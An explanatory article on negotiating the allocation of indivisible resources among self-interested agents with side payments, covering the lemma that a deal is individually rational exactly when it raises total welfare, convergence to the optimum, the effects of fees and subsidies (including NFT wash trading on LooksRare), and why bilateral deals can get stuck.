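# Negotiating Over Resources With Side Payments: How Bilateral and Multilateral Deals Maximise Total Welfare

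## The setting: agents, resources, deals and money

Resource allocation by negotiation lies on the border between computer science and economics. Several agents (people, companies, or computer programs acting for them) each hold some things that others may want more than they do. They trade in a series of deals, with payments that ensure nobody loses by a deal they take part in. Chevaleyre, Dunne and colleagues (2006) note in their survey, *Issues in Multiagent Resource Allocation*, that computer scientists usually ask how to find a good distribution of the items, while economists ask what makes a distribution good. The theory of deals with side payments addresses both questions. Its central result is that, under certain important conditions, trading between self-interested agents ends at the distribution with the largest total value.

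### Agents, resources and valuations

The model in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2006) has a finite set of at least two agents and a finite set of resources. The resources are indivisible, so nobody can own half of one, and non-sharable, so each belongs to one agent at a time. A painting or a delivery slot meets both conditions. Electricity is divisible, but a seller can often split a divisible good into blocks. Chevaleyre and colleagues give the example of 10,000 litres of orange juice, which traders could treat as 200 units of 50 litres each. Photographs from a shared satellite are sharable, since the operator can send the same image to several customers.

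An allocation assigns every resource to exactly one agent, and an agent may receive no resources. The resources an agent holds are its bundle. With $n$ agents and $m$ resources there are $n^m$ possible allocations, because each resource has $n$ possible holders. For example, ten agents and twenty resources give $10^{20}$ allocations.

Each agent $i$ has a valuation $v_i$, a function that assigns a monetary value to each bundle. The model doesn't restrict these values, so the value of a bundle need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. But an agent cares only about its own bundle, not about who holds the other resources.

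A small example from Endriss and colleagues, with three agents and two resources $r_1$ and $r_2$, shows how much can already happen:

| Bundle | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $r_1$ only | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| $r_2$ only | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| $r_1$ and $r_2$ | 8 | 17 | 7 |

Agent 1 values the two resources independently, at 5 and 3, so the pair is worth 8 to it. For agent 2 the resources complement each other, and are worth 4 and 2 separately but 17 together. For agent 3 they partly duplicate each other, so the pair is worth 7, although the separate values add up to 8.

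### The total, and a weaker standard

The measure of success in this theory is utilitarian social welfare, the sum of all agents' valuations of the bundles they hold:

$$sw(A) = \sum_i v_i(A(i))$$

Here $A(i)$ is the bundle that agent $i$ holds in allocation $A$. For a fixed set of agents, the allocation with the largest sum is also the one with the largest average. With three agents and two resources there are nine allocations, and their totals fit in one grid:

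| | $r_2$ with agent 1 | $r_2$ with agent 2 | $r_2$ with agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$r_1$ with agent 1** | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| **$r_1$ with agent 2** | 7 | 17 | 10 |
| **$r_1$ with agent 3** | 5 | 4 | 7 |

The highest total is 17, with agent 2 holding both resources. The second-highest is 11, which results from giving each resource to the agent who values it most on its own. Agent 1 gets $r_1$, which it values at 5, and agent 3 gets $r_2$, which it values at 6. Allocating the resources by their individual values therefore loses more than a third of the available value.

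The sum does not reflect how the value is spread among the agents. In the allocation with the highest sum, agents 1 and 3 hold nothing. Welfare economists have other measures, such as egalitarian welfare, which ranks allocations by the welfare of the worst-off agent. That measure doesn't help in this example, because dividing two resources among three agents always leaves somebody with zero. Endriss and colleagues treat the choice of measure as a design decision that depends on the application. The sum reasonably measures the profit generated by internet traders who owe each other nothing, but when several owners have jointly paid for a satellite, each will expect a decent share.

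An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change could make one agent better off without making another worse off. It need not have the largest total. If only the bundles count and no money changes hands, seven of the nine allocations are Pareto optimal. In the other two, agent 3 holds $r_1$ while someone else holds $r_2$. If agent 1 has $r_2$, for instance, the two agents can swap, which takes agent 1 from 3 to 5 and agent 3 from 2 to 6. The seven Pareto optimal allocations have totals from 7 to 17, so knowing that an allocation is Pareto optimal tells us very little about how far its total falls below the maximum.

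### What money adds

The allocation in which agent 1 holds both resources is Pareto optimal if agents can only hand over goods, because any change takes something away from agent 1. But agent 2 values the pair at 17, while agent 1 values it at only 8. If agent 2 buys the pair for 12, agent 1 gains 4 and agent 2 gains 5.

This calculation already assumes a particular attitude to money, which economists call quasi-linear utility. An agent's utility is its valuation of its bundle minus the money it has paid so far. Endriss (2013), in *Distributed Fair Division*, a set of lecture slides, writes this as

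$$u_i(B, x) = v_i(B) - x$$

where $B$ is the bundle and $x$ the agent's payment balance, the sum of its payments over all deals to date. The balance is negative for an agent that has received more than it has paid. After the sale above, agent 1 has a balance of −12 and a utility of 0 + 12 = 12, and agent 2 has a balance of 12 and a utility of 17 − 12 = 5. In the 2006 paper the word "utility" stands for the valuation alone, which is harmless there but confusing once one wants to track who has paid what.

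Quasi-linearity is a strong assumption. It means that a unit of money is worth the same to every agent, however much that agent has already paid, and that an agent's cash balance has no lower limit. Since what one agent pays, others receive, the balances add up to zero, so money cancels out and the sum of utilities equals the sum of valuations.

### Deals and the agents that accept them

A deal is a move from one allocation to another, with or without payments, and is formally a pair of allocations, before and after. The agents involved are those whose bundles change. A one-resource deal, also called a 1-deal or O-contract, passes a single resource from one agent to another. A bilateral deal changes the bundles of exactly two agents, whatever the number of resources, so every one-resource deal is bilateral. A multilateral deal changes the bundles of three or more agents. For example, "I give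 you this if you give me that and something else to John" requires all three parties to agree together.

In the example, suppose agent 1 holds $r_1$ and agent 3 holds $r_2$, the allocation with total 11. There are eight other allocations, so eight deals are possible. Four move a single resource. One is a swap between agents 1 and 3, which is bilateral but moves two resources. The other three are multilateral, including the one in which agents 1 and 3 each give their resource to agent 2.

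The theory assumes that agents are self-interested and myopic. A self-interested agent agrees to a deal only if the deal leaves it strictly better off, payment included. A myopic agent judges each deal by itself, so it never accepts a loss in the hope of making it up later. If a deal would reduce the value of its bundle from 8 to 5, it must receive more than 3 in money as part of that same deal. This is a crude model of a trader, but it means that an agent doesn't need to forecast what the others will do next, and that whether a deal is acceptable depends only on the agents taking part in it.

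The theory covers which deals can happen and where they lead, but not bargaining tactics such as how to open a negotiation or when to bluff. In the sale above, any price between 8 and 17 would have suited both agents, and the model gives no reason to choose 12 over the others. Endriss and colleagues assume that a deal goes ahead whenever some set of payments would make every participant better off, and they leave open how the agents agree on the payments. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail, because agents who do not know each other's values may hold out for a better price and miss a deal that would have benefited both.

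### From distributed computing to trade

The model comes from a problem in computer engineering. Reid Smith, at a Canadian defence research laboratory, was working on networks of processors that had to solve a problem together with no central controller. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) borrowed the idea of contracting. A processor with a task to hand out becomes its manager and announces the task to the others. Idle processors suited to the task send bids, and the manager awards a contract to the bidder it rates most suitable. The winner can split the task and become a manager in turn.

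Smith's worked example was a network of sensors tracking vehicle traffic. Managers with plenty of computing power looked for sensor nodes to supply signal data. Each sensor node bid to the nearest manager, stating its position and the types of sensor it had, and the manager chose a set of bidders that covered its area with a suitable mix. No prices were involved, since the processors all belonged to one system and served the same goal.

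Sandholm (1993), in *An Implementation of the Contract Net Protocol Based on Marginal Cost Calculations*, introduced prices and agents with different interests. In its road haulage setting, dispatch centres of different companies had their own deliveries and vehicles, and their territories overlapped. A centre worked out how much it would save by dropping a delivery from its routes and announced that figure as the most it would pay another centre to take the job. Another centre worked out what it would cost to add the delivery to its own routes, and bid if the cost was lower. If dropping the delivery saves the first centre 90 and adding it costs the second 60, any price in between benefits both, and the total cost of transport falls by 30.

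The routing problems were too hard to solve exactly, so the centres in Sandholm's system relied on quick estimates and could occasionally sign contracts that lost them money. Sandholm also ran into the left-shoe-right-shoe problem. If two deliveries are close together, dropping one saves little because the truck still has to go there, while dropping both saves the whole trip. To address this, he let centres negotiate over groups of deliveries as single items.

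By 1998 Sandholm had turned this into a general theory of which types of contract suffice for reaching the allocation of tasks with the lowest total cost. *On Optimal Outcomes of Negotiations over Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2003) carried the results over from tasks with costs to resources with values, and added a version for agents that cannot pay each other. Their 2006 paper gathered the results and extended them to other measures of welfare. The step from tasks to resources is mostly a change of sign, because a task is a resource with a negative value and the lowest total cost is the highest total value. However, the model leaves out the order in which real tasks often have to be done, because an allocation records only who holds what.

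### With or without an auctioneer

The negotiation is decentralised, so the final allocation results from many local agreements and no single party decides it. A combinatorial auction is a centralised alternative, in which bidders state what they would pay for whole bundles and an auctioneer computes who gets what.

The advantages of using an auctioneer are largely practical. Communication is simple because everyone sends bids to one place and waits, and by the mid-2000s algorithms could find the best allocation reasonably quickly. When Chevaleyre and colleagues wrote their survey, they put the limit at hundreds of items and thousands of bids. But it can be hard to find an auctioneer with enough computing power and the trust of everyone taking part. The auctioneer also needs to know all the goods and bids. *Multiagent resource allocation* (Chevaleyre, Dunne and colleagues, 2005), a report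 on a research meeting, gives the example of grid computing, where users assemble computing resources from many different owners and nobody can realistically have that knowledge.

Smith favoured negotiation because it avoids a central bottleneck, has no single machine whose failure stops everything, and lets new machines join without a formal introduction. Negotiation suited Sandholm's dispatch centres because the problem kept changing, as new orders came in and trucks left between one contract and the next. Where the best allocation cannot be reached anyway, a series of small improvements may be enough.

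Separate two-party negotiations can lead to worse results. A buyer who assembles a package this way has to choose an order for the negotiations, and may commit to the first component only to find that it rules out the others. Chevaleyre and colleagues expected such a system to cope with large numbers of participants but to produce worse results than an auction, though they presented this as an intuition to be treated with caution. Decentralising does not make the underlying computation easier either. At the 2005 meeting, Paul Dunne, a computer scientist at Liverpool, argued that outside very restricted settings every allocation method, including auctions, eventually runs into problems that no known algorithm solves efficiently.

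## Payments that sum to zero, and why trade reaches the largest total

When agent 2 buys both resources from agent 1 for 12, both agents gain because the price lies between what the two resources are worth to each of them. It is harder to check whether a deal can benefit everyone involved when five agents exchange a dozen resources and some want compensation, but the answer still depends only on the surplus, which is the amount by which the deal raises total welfare. If the surplus is positive, some set of payments makes the deal acceptable to everyone. If it is zero or negative, no such payments exist. The theory's central result follows from this.

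### Payment functions and individual rationality

A payment function $p$ gives an amount of money for each agent, subject to one condition:

$$\sum_i p(i) = 0$$

If $p(i)$ is positive, agent $i$ pays that amount, and if it is negative, agent $i$ receives it. The function records each agent's net payment, but not who pays whom. Suppose agents 1 and 3 each give a resource to agent 2, who pays 7 to agent 1 and 8 to agent 3. The payment function is then (−7, 15, −8). The function would be the same if agent 2 paid all 15 to agent 1 and agent 1 passed 8 on to agent 3.

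Because the payments sum to zero, a deal moves money between agents without adding or removing any. Almost everything below depends on this property.

Endriss and colleagues call a deal from allocation $A$ to allocation $A'$ individually rational if there is a payment function $p$ such that

$$v_i(A') - v_i(A) > p(i)$$

for every agent $i$, where $v_i(A)$ is short for the value agent $i$ places on its own bundle in $A$. The left side is the agent's gain in value, which is negative if it gives up more than it gets. So each agent must pay less than it gains, or receive more than it loses.

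The one exception is that an agent whose bundle does not change may have a payment of zero. Without this exception, such an agent would have to receive money in every deal, because its gain in value is zero and the inequality is strict. The others still cannot charge the agent, because a positive payment would break the rule.

The definition fits myopic agents, who want to gain from every deal. In *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation*, Dunne explains why an agent might insist on this. Suppose one agent makes all the proposals and the other can only accept or reject them. If the second agent accepts a loss now because it expects a better deal later, the first agent has no obligation to propose that deal, and the loss may be permanent. Dunne compares this to sending $10 to each of five strangers because a chain letter promises much more in return, which it is not excessively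 cautious to refuse.

The other reason is computational. A resource may become useful only after many further deals, and an agent with limited computing power may be unable to look that far ahead.

### Why a deal is acceptable exactly when it raises the total

In 2003, Endriss and colleagues stated as a lemma that a deal from $A$ to $A'$ is individually rational if and only if it increases total welfare, meaning $sw(A) < sw(A')$.

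Suppose first that the deal is individually rational, so that suitable payments exist. Write down the inequality for each agent and add them all up:

$$\sum_i \left[v_i(A') - v_i(A)\right] > \sum_i p(i) = 0$$

The left side is the surplus, the total after the deal minus the total before it. The right side is zero because the payments cancel. A resource that moves must leave one bundle and enter another, so every deal has at least two participants. The surplus is therefore strictly positive even if some bystanders contribute only 0 = 0, and the deal raises the total.

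The price does not affect this sum. When agent 1 sold the pair for 12, the two gains were 4 and 5. At a price of 16, they would be 8 and 1. Either way they add up to 9, the difference between 17 and 8.

For the other direction, suppose that the deal raises the total by a surplus $S > 0$. We have to find payments that leave everyone better off. Endriss and colleagues use

$$p(i) = \left[v_i(A') - v_i(A)\right] - \frac{S}{n}$$

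The formula works like a common pot. Each agent whose value rises puts in its gain, and each agent whose value falls takes out enough to cover its loss. Everyone is now as well off as before the deal, and the pot contains the surplus $S$, which is the total gains minus the total losses. The $n$ agents then divide the pot equally, so each ends up better off by $S/n$. The payments sum to zero because the pot is now empty. This completes the proof.

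The formula is correct, but it gives money to agents who took no part in the deal. Suppose agent 1 holds $r_1$ and agent 2 holds $r_2$, so that the total is 7, and agent 2 passes $r_2$ to agent 3. Agent 2 loses 2 and agent 3 gains 6, so the surplus is 4. Under the formula, agent 3 pays 14/3, agent 2 receives 10/3, and agent 1, who was not involved, receives 4/3.

Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet, in *Distributed Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods*, also give a local version, in which only the participants share the surplus. If the deal has $k$ participants, each of them pays its gain minus $S/k$, and everyone else pays nothing. In the example agent 3 pays 4 to agent 2, and agent 1 is not involved. This always works because a bystander's bundle, and therefore its value, does not change. The surplus is simply the sum of the participants' own gains and losses:

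$$S = \sum_{i \text{ takes part}} \left[v_i(A') - v_i(A)\right]$$

The participants in a deal don't need to know the group's total welfare, what anyone else holds, or how many other agents there are. They only need to find out whether their combined gains exceed their combined losses. If so, the deal raises the group's total, whether or not anyone cares about it.

The proof works for any division of the surplus that gives each participant something, and equal shares are the simplest choice. *Reaching Envy-free States in Distributed Negotiation Settings* (Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues, 2007) uses a version that also pays bystanders, but the choice doesn't affect whether trade reaches the largest total.

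The lemma can also be used to rule deals out. In the allocation with total 7, suppose agent 1 considers selling $r_1$ to agent 3. Agent 1 would want more than 5 and agent 3 would pay less than 2, so no price works. The sale would have reduced the total from 7 to 4. A swap between agents 1 and 2 also fails, because agent 1 would drop from 5 to 3 and want more than 2 in compensation, while agent 2 would rise from 2 to 4 and pay less than 2. The swap would have left the total at 7.

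The two conditions are so closely tied that Dunne leaves out the payments and defines an individually rational deal as one that raises the total. By the lemma, agents who trade for their own benefit and can pay each other raise the sum of values, so the sum is also the natural welfare measure for a system of such agents. It is not necessarily the fairest measure, but as Endriss and colleagues noted in 2003, a designer who wants to raise the welfare of the worst-off agent instead would first have to give the agents a different rule for accepting deals.

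### Why trade ends at the largest total

The resource version of Sandholm's main 1998 theorem is that any sequence of individually rational deals eventually leads to an allocation with the largest possible total welfare. This follows quickly from the lemma.

Every deal strictly raises the total, so the agents can never return to an allocation they have left. Since there are only finitely many allocations, trade must end.

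When the agents stop making deals, their allocation must have the largest total. Suppose they stopped at an allocation $A$ and some other allocation $A'$ had a larger total. Any move from one allocation to another counts as a deal, and moving from $A$ to $A'$ would raise the total, so by the lemma there would be payments that left every participant better off. The agents would then have made this deal rather than stopping at $A$.

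The definition of individual rationality needs its strict inequality to rule out endless trading. If agents also accepted deals that left them no better and no worse off, agents 1 and 2 could make the swap with zero surplus, reverse it, and repeat this forever.

Dunne describes the possible deals as a graph in which each allocation is a point and each deal is an arrow from one point to another. The example has nine points and 72 arrows, and individually rational agents follow only the arrows that lead to a larger total. Every point has an arrow to every other point, so agents cannot get stuck at a local optimum, where no arrow leads to a larger total even though another allocation has one. From the starting allocation, whose total is 7, four of the eight arrows lead to larger totals of 8, 10, 11 and 17. From the allocation with total 11, only one does, and it leads to 17.

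The theorem covers any sequence of deals that benefit the agents making them, so no early deal, however short-sighted, can prevent the agents from reaching the best allocation. Endriss and colleagues acknowledge that the result can look trivial, because the agents could always move from any allocation to the best one in a single deal. But that deal would require all the agents to coordinate, and somebody would first have to find the best allocation among what may be an enormous number of possibilities. As Chevaleyre and colleagues emphasise, the theorem applies to agents who do none of this and simply make whatever deals benefit them at the time.

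A search that accepts only improvements can normally get stuck at a local maximum, and must then backtrack or accept a temporary loss to do better. Agents who can make any deal with side payments never need to do either.

The agents also don't need to finish negotiating to benefit. Each deal leaves every participant better off, so at any point every agent that has traded has a higher utility than at the start, and no other agent has a lower one. If time runs out after three deals, the agents keep the gains from those three. For large problems, where nobody can expect to find the best allocation, this may well be the more useful part of the result.

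The theorem guarantees that an acceptable deal exists whenever the total is below its maximum, but not that the agents will find it or agree on a price. The deal may also be complicated. If the agents in the example have reached the allocation with total 11, the only deal left is for agents 1 and 3 both to sell to agent 2 at the same time. If nobody proposes this three-way deal, the total will stay at 11.

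*Decentralized Dynamics in Trading Networks* (Finster, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) models trade without joint agreement. Agents post price offers for each possible trade with their neighbours. At each step, a randomly chosen agent picks the set of trades it likes best given the others' offers. It matches the prices of those trades, and on the rest it raises its asking price or lowers its bid by a small fixed amount. As in the theory of deals, each agent is myopic and payments between buyer and seller sum to zero.

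Yet these negotiations can go on forever. Finster and colleagues construct a case in which the offers come as close as one likes to prices at which everyone's preferred trades would fit together, but the average loss of welfare stays above a fixed level, however small the price steps. The process can cycle because an agent in this model can drop a trade without its partner's consent, even when this leaves the partner worse off and lowers total welfare. In the theory of deals, by contrast, undoing a deal is itself a deal and would lower the total, so at least one participant would refuse.

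Finster and colleagues also give a simple example of a beneficial trade that doesn't happen. A buyer values an item at 2 and the seller has no costs, but the buyer bids −1 and the seller asks for 3. Neither can do better by changing only its own offer, because the buyer would have to pay 3 and the seller would have to accept −1. They can obtain the surplus of 2 only if both change their offers at once. Endriss and colleagues rule out this problem by assumption, since they treat a deal as a single joint step.

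### Different routes to the same total

In the example, agent 1 again starts with $r_1$ and agent 2 with $r_2$. Nobody has paid anything yet, so the agents' utilities are the values of their bundles, 5, 2 and 0.

On one route, agent 2 first sells $r_2$ to agent 3 for 4. Agent 2 values $r_2$ at 2 and agent 3 values it at 6, so each gains 2. Agent 2 then buys both resources, paying 7 to agent 1 and 8 to agent 3. Agent 1 values its resource at 5 and agent 3 values $r_2$ at 6, so each gains 2. Agent 2 also gains 2, because it pays 15 in total for a bundle it values at 17.

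| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| After agent 2 sells $r_2$ for 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| After agent 2 buys both for 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 17 |

Agent 2 paid 15 and had earlier received 4, so its payment balance is 11 and its final utility is 6. Agent 3 ends with no resources, but it paid 4 and received 8, so its utility is 4.

Alternatively, agent 2 can buy $r_1$ from agent 1 for 10. Agent 1 loses 5 in value, and the value of agent 2's bundle rises from 2 to 17, so each gains 5 after the payment.

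| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| After agent 2 buys $r_1$ for 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 17 |

Both routes end with agent 2 holding both resources and a total of 17, but the total is divided quite differently. Agent 3 ends with 4 on the first route and nothing on the second, although it contributes nothing to the final allocation on either. It gets 4 on the first route because it happened to own $r_2$ when agent 2 wanted that resource back.

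Agent 2 sold $r_2$ for 4 and bought it back for 8, which in hindsight was a mistake. With more foresight, it would have refused the first sale and dealt directly with agent 1, and both of them would have ended up better off. Agent 2 accepted the first sale because it was myopic and the sale was a good deal on its own. The theorem guarantees that the total reaches its maximum, but not that agents avoid this kind of regret.

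The longest possible sequence of deals from this starting point passes through the totals 8, 10, 11 and 17. Agent 1 buys $r_2$ from agent 2, then sells $r_1$ to agent 2 and $r_2$ to agent 3 in a single deal, then buys $r_1$ back, and finally agent 2 buys both resources. If the participants share the surplus of each deal equally, the agents end up with utilities of 8⅔, 5⅔ and 2⅔. Each resource leaves its original holder and returns at least once, and the agents' utilities still sum to 17.

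The surpluses are 4 and 6 along the first route, 10 along the second, and 1, 2, 1 and 6 along the third, so they add up to 10 on every route. Each surplus is the total after a deal minus the total before it, so when we add the surpluses along a route, the intermediate totals cancel, leaving the last total minus the first.

### What a fee on every deal does

To see how much depends on payments summing to zero, suppose that they don't. Let some outside party, such as a broker or a tax office, collect a fee $f$ on every deal. What the participants pay now has to cover the fee, so

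$$\sum_i p(i) = f$$

Adding up the agents' inequalities as before now shows that the surplus $S$ must exceed the fee $f$. Conversely, if $S$ is greater than $f$, the participants can pool their gains, cover the losses, pay the fee, and share the remaining $S - f$. So a deal is now acceptable exactly when its surplus exceeds the fee. The agents will turn down deals that would raise the total by $f$ or less, and trade stops once no remaining deal has a surplus greater than $f$.

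If the agents can make any deal they like, the final total is at most $f$ below the maximum. When trade stops, they could still move directly to the best allocation but have rejected that deal, so its surplus is at most $f$.

If all values are whole numbers, any deal that raises the total raises it by at least 1, so a fee below 1 never blocks such a deal. Finster and colleagues use the same fact for trading networks in which a lower price for one purchase never makes an agent want more of another. If no agent wants to change its offers, and the gaps between the buyers' and sellers' offers add up to less than 1 over all trades, the agreed trades already give the largest possible total.

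A larger fee can also make the final total depend on the order of the deals again. Suppose the fee is 6.5, agent 3 holds $r_1$ and agent 2 holds $r_2$. This is the worst allocation, with a total of 4. A direct deal to the best allocation has a surplus of 13, which covers the fee. But the agents might first make the deal that gives $r_1$ to agent 1 and $r_2$ to agent 3, which raises the total to 11 and has a surplus of 7, also enough to cover the fee. Moving from there to the best allocation would add only 6, which is less than the fee, so the agents stay at 11. If payments summed to zero, the order of the deals would not affect the final total.

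The loss to society comes from the deals that the fee prevents. The fee itself is not necessarily a loss, since whoever collects it can spend it. Taxes on house sales are a good example, although they are usually a percentage of the price rather than a flat fee. If a seller values a house at $400,000 and the sale is taxed at 1.1%, a buyer must value it at more than about $404,400 for a sale to be possible. A household that values the house at slightly less than that will not buy it.

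Toronto introduced a tax of this size in early 2008. *The effects of land transfer taxes on real estate markets*, a study of the city's market for single-family homes, estimates that the tax reduced the number of sales by 15%. House prices fell by about the amount of the tax, which suggests that sellers bore most of the burden. Compared with a property tax that raised the same revenue, the tax reduced welfare by about $1 for every $8 collected.

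*To own or to rent?* (2025) gives a much higher estimate of the loss, at 111% of the revenue. In its model, households decide when to move and whether to own or rent, and investors buy homes to let. More than half of the loss arises because the tax distorts the choice between owning and renting. The two estimates measure different things, which makes the gap between them less surprising, and the larger one depends more heavily on its model. Both works find that the tax causes fewer people to move house, as expected if sales with a small surplus are the first to disappear.

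### What a subsidy does

Suppose instead that an outside party adds money to every deal. With a subsidy of $g$, the payments sum to $-g$, and a deal is acceptable whenever its surplus is greater than $-g$. The agents will then agree to deals that lower the total by less than the subsidy.

This undermines the first half of the convergence proof, because the agents can now return to an allocation that they have left. Suppose the subsidy is 7 per deal and agent 2 holds both resources, which gives the maximum total of 17. The agents can move to the allocation with total 11 by giving $r_1$ to agent 1 and $r_2$ to agent 3. This lowers the total by 6, but the subsidy covers the loss and leaves 1 for the participants to share. Moving back then adds 6 in value and another 7 in subsidy. The round trip restores the original allocation and leaves the agents 14 richer, so they have a reason to keep repeating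 it.

A smaller subsidy can be harmful too. With a subsidy of 2, the best allocation is stable once the agents reach it, because every other allocation has a total at least 6 lower. But they might never reach it, because they could alternate between an allocation with total 7 and one with total 8 for as long as somebody pays the subsidy.

Something very like this happened on LooksRare, a marketplace for NFTs (blockchain tokens that each record who owns a particular digital item). LooksRare opened in January 2022 and rewarded users with its own tokens, which they could exchange for other currencies. Each day it divided a fixed number of these tokens among users in proportion to their trading volume that day. So it paid people to trade even when the trade didn't move an item to someone who valued it more.

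*A Game of NFTs* (2022) searches public transaction records for wash trades, in which the same person or a group of colluding accounts is on both sides of the sale. In one case, two accounts sold a single NFT back and forth eight times in less than an hour. The price started at about 930 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and fell at each sale by exactly the amount of the previous fee. The accounts paid about 115 ether in fees, worth roughly $390,000 at the time, and claimed reward tokens worth about $1.49 million, for a net gain of about $1.1 million.

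LooksRare's fee came to 2% of the trading volume, which on its own would have made it pointless for the accounts to sell the NFT to each other. But LooksRare also subsidised trades with rewards of nearly 8% of the volume, so every sale between the accounts made a profit.

Wash trades made up about 85% of LooksRare's total volume, or $3.3 billion. They made up about 0.5% on OpenSea, a larger marketplace without trading rewards. Of the 457 wash trading operations on LooksRare whose accounts claimed their rewards, 365 made a profit. *The Dark Side of NFTs* (2023), a separate study, finds that wash trading across the NFT market peaked on 11 January 2022, the day after LooksRare opened.

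It's hard to explain this pattern without the rewards, although people who already intended to manipulate the market may have simply moved to where it paid best. The size of the subsidy also seems to matter. Rarible, another marketplace, rewarded users for their trading volume too, and over 90% of the wash trading operations that claimed rewards there were profitable. But the profitable operations averaged only about 4 ether in volume, compared with about 3,000 on LooksRare, and wash trades made up less than 3% of Rarible's total volume.

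## Why deals between two agents can get stuck

The guarantee that trade reaches the highest total welfare assumes that agents can make any deal, including one that moves forty resources among a dozen owners. Most systems built on Smith's contract net only let one agent pass one item to another. Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet, in *Simple Negotiation Schemes for Agents with Simple Preferences*, consider one-item negotiation entirely feasible to build and anything much more complex very challenging. Agents limited to such deals still accept only those that raise total welfare, so they can get stuck at an allocation where no deal open to them would raise it but a larger deal would.

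### Sandholm's contract types

Sandholm classified deals by how resources change hands. The simplest, which he called an original contract, transfers a single resource. In a cluster deal, one agent passes several resources to another at once. In a swap, two agents exchange one resource each. A multiagent deal involves more than two agents, each of whom passes at most one resource to each of the others. For each type, there are situations where only a deal of that type can improve the allocation.

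Endriss and colleagues give an example in which two resources have to be sold together. Agent 1 holds both $r_1$ and $r_2$ and values the pair at 7, but $r_1$ alone at 2 and $r_2$ alone at 3. Agent 2 values the pair at 8 and either resource alone at 3. Total welfare is 7, and would be 8 if agent 2 held both resources. If agent 1 sells only $r_1$, it loses 4 and agent 2 gains 3. If it sells only $r_2$, it loses 5 and agent 2 gains 3. No price would make either sale benefit both agents, but agent 2 could buy the pair for 7.5 and leave each agent better off by 0.5. Sandholm's dispatch centres had the same problem with two deliveries close together.

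Swaps matter when an agent needs a resource but doesn't much care which one. In an example from Chevaleyre and colleagues, agent 1 values $r_1$ at 1, $r_2$ at 2 and the pair at 3. Agent 2 values either resource, or both together, at 5. Agent 1 holds $r_1$ and agent 2 holds $r_2$, so the total is 6. If agent 2 sells $r_2$, it loses 5 and agent 1 gains only 2. If agent 1 sells $r_1$, it loses 1 and agent 2 gains nothing. But if they swap, agent 1 gains 1 and agent 2 loses nothing, so the total rises to 7 and any payment between 0 and 1 from agent 1 to agent 2 leaves both better off.

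Agents can get stuck even when they can use all of these types of deal. Suppose agent 1 owns two vans and agent 2 owns a lorry. Agent 1 has a job worth 10 that only the lorry can do. Agent 2 has a job worth 10 that it can do with the lorry or with both vans. Only agent 2 can work, so the total is 10. If they exchange the lorry for the two vans, both can work and the total is 20. No other deal raises the total, because selling the lorry just moves the 10 from agent 2 to agent 1, and agent 2 can't do its job with one van. None of the types covers this exchange. Items move in both directions, so it isn't a cluster deal, and agent 1 passes two items to the same partner, so it isn't a swap or a multiagent deal.

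Sandholm therefore added a combined type, the OCSM-contract, named after the initials of the other four. It allows any number of agents and resources in one step. Every deal in the theory is an OCSM-contract, so the convergence theorem is about OCSM-contracts.

Sandholm's types classify deals by the pattern of exchange, not by the number of agents. The lorry deal, for example, is a combined contract but needs only two agents. The next step is to allow every exchange between two agents, however many items it moves, and see whether such deals are enough to maximise total welfare.

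### Stuck at 11

Bilateral deals are enough to maximise total welfare when there are only two agents, because every deal is then bilateral and the convergence theorem applies unchanged, but they may not be enough with three. In the running example, when agent 1 holds $r_1$ and agent 3 holds $r_2$, total welfare is 11 and the agents can make five bilateral deals.

| Bilateral deal | Gains and losses in value | Total afterwards |
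|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 sells $r_1$ to agent 2 | agent 1 −5, agent 2 +4 | 10 |
| Agent 3 sells $r_2$ to agent 2 | agent 3 −6, agent 2 +2 | 7 |
| Agent 3 sells $r_2$ to agent 1 | agent 3 −6, agent 1 +3 | 8 |
| Agent 1 sells $r_1$ to agent 3 | agent 1 −5, agent 3 +1 | 7 |
| Agents 1 and 3 swap | agent 1 −2, agent 3 −4 | 5 |

All five deals lower total welfare, so no payments can make any of them acceptable to both agents. Agent 2 would pay up to 17 for the pair, and the two owners together want only a little more than 11. But the two resources have different owners, and agent 2 will pay less for either one alone than its owner wants.

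This is the only allocation, apart from the best one, where bilateral trade stops. From six of the other seven, a single bilateral deal can reach the total of 17. However, from each of the seven, the agents can also reach 11 through bilateral deals that benefit everyone involved. For instance, when agent 1 holds $r_1$ and agent 2 holds $r_2$, agent 2's sale of $r_2$ to agent 3 ends the trading at 11, although trading continued to 17 when three-way deals were possible. So the most useful part of the convergence theorem, that an early deal can never rule out the best allocation, no longer holds.

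There's also no limit to how much the agents can lose. If agent 2 valued the pair at 1,000 instead of 17, the numbers in the table would be the same and the total would stay at 11, because no bilateral deal from this allocation gives agent 2 both resources.

### Three agents who must move at once

In the running example, agent 2 wants to combine two things. Chevaleyre and colleagues describe a different trap, in which each agent wants just one resource. There are three agents and three resources, with these values:

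| | $r_1$ only | $r_2$ only | $r_3$ only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

Any other bundle is worth 0. At the start, agent 1 holds $r_2$, agent 2 holds $r_3$ and agent 3 holds $r_1$, so each has its second choice and the total is 12. Each would get its first choice, for a total of 15, if agent 3 passed $r_1$ to agent 1, agent 1 passed $r_2$ to agent 2, and agent 2 passed $r_3$ to agent 3.

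Each agent gains 1 from this exchange, so they would all agree to it without payment. But they can't reach it through deals between pairs. If agents 1 and 3 swap, agent 1 gets its favourite but agent 3 gets $r_2$, which is worthless to it. Agent 1 gains 1, agent 3 loses 4, and the total falls to 9. The other two swaps have the same result. A one-way sale is even worse, because it leaves the seller with nothing and the buyer with two resources that are worth 0 together.

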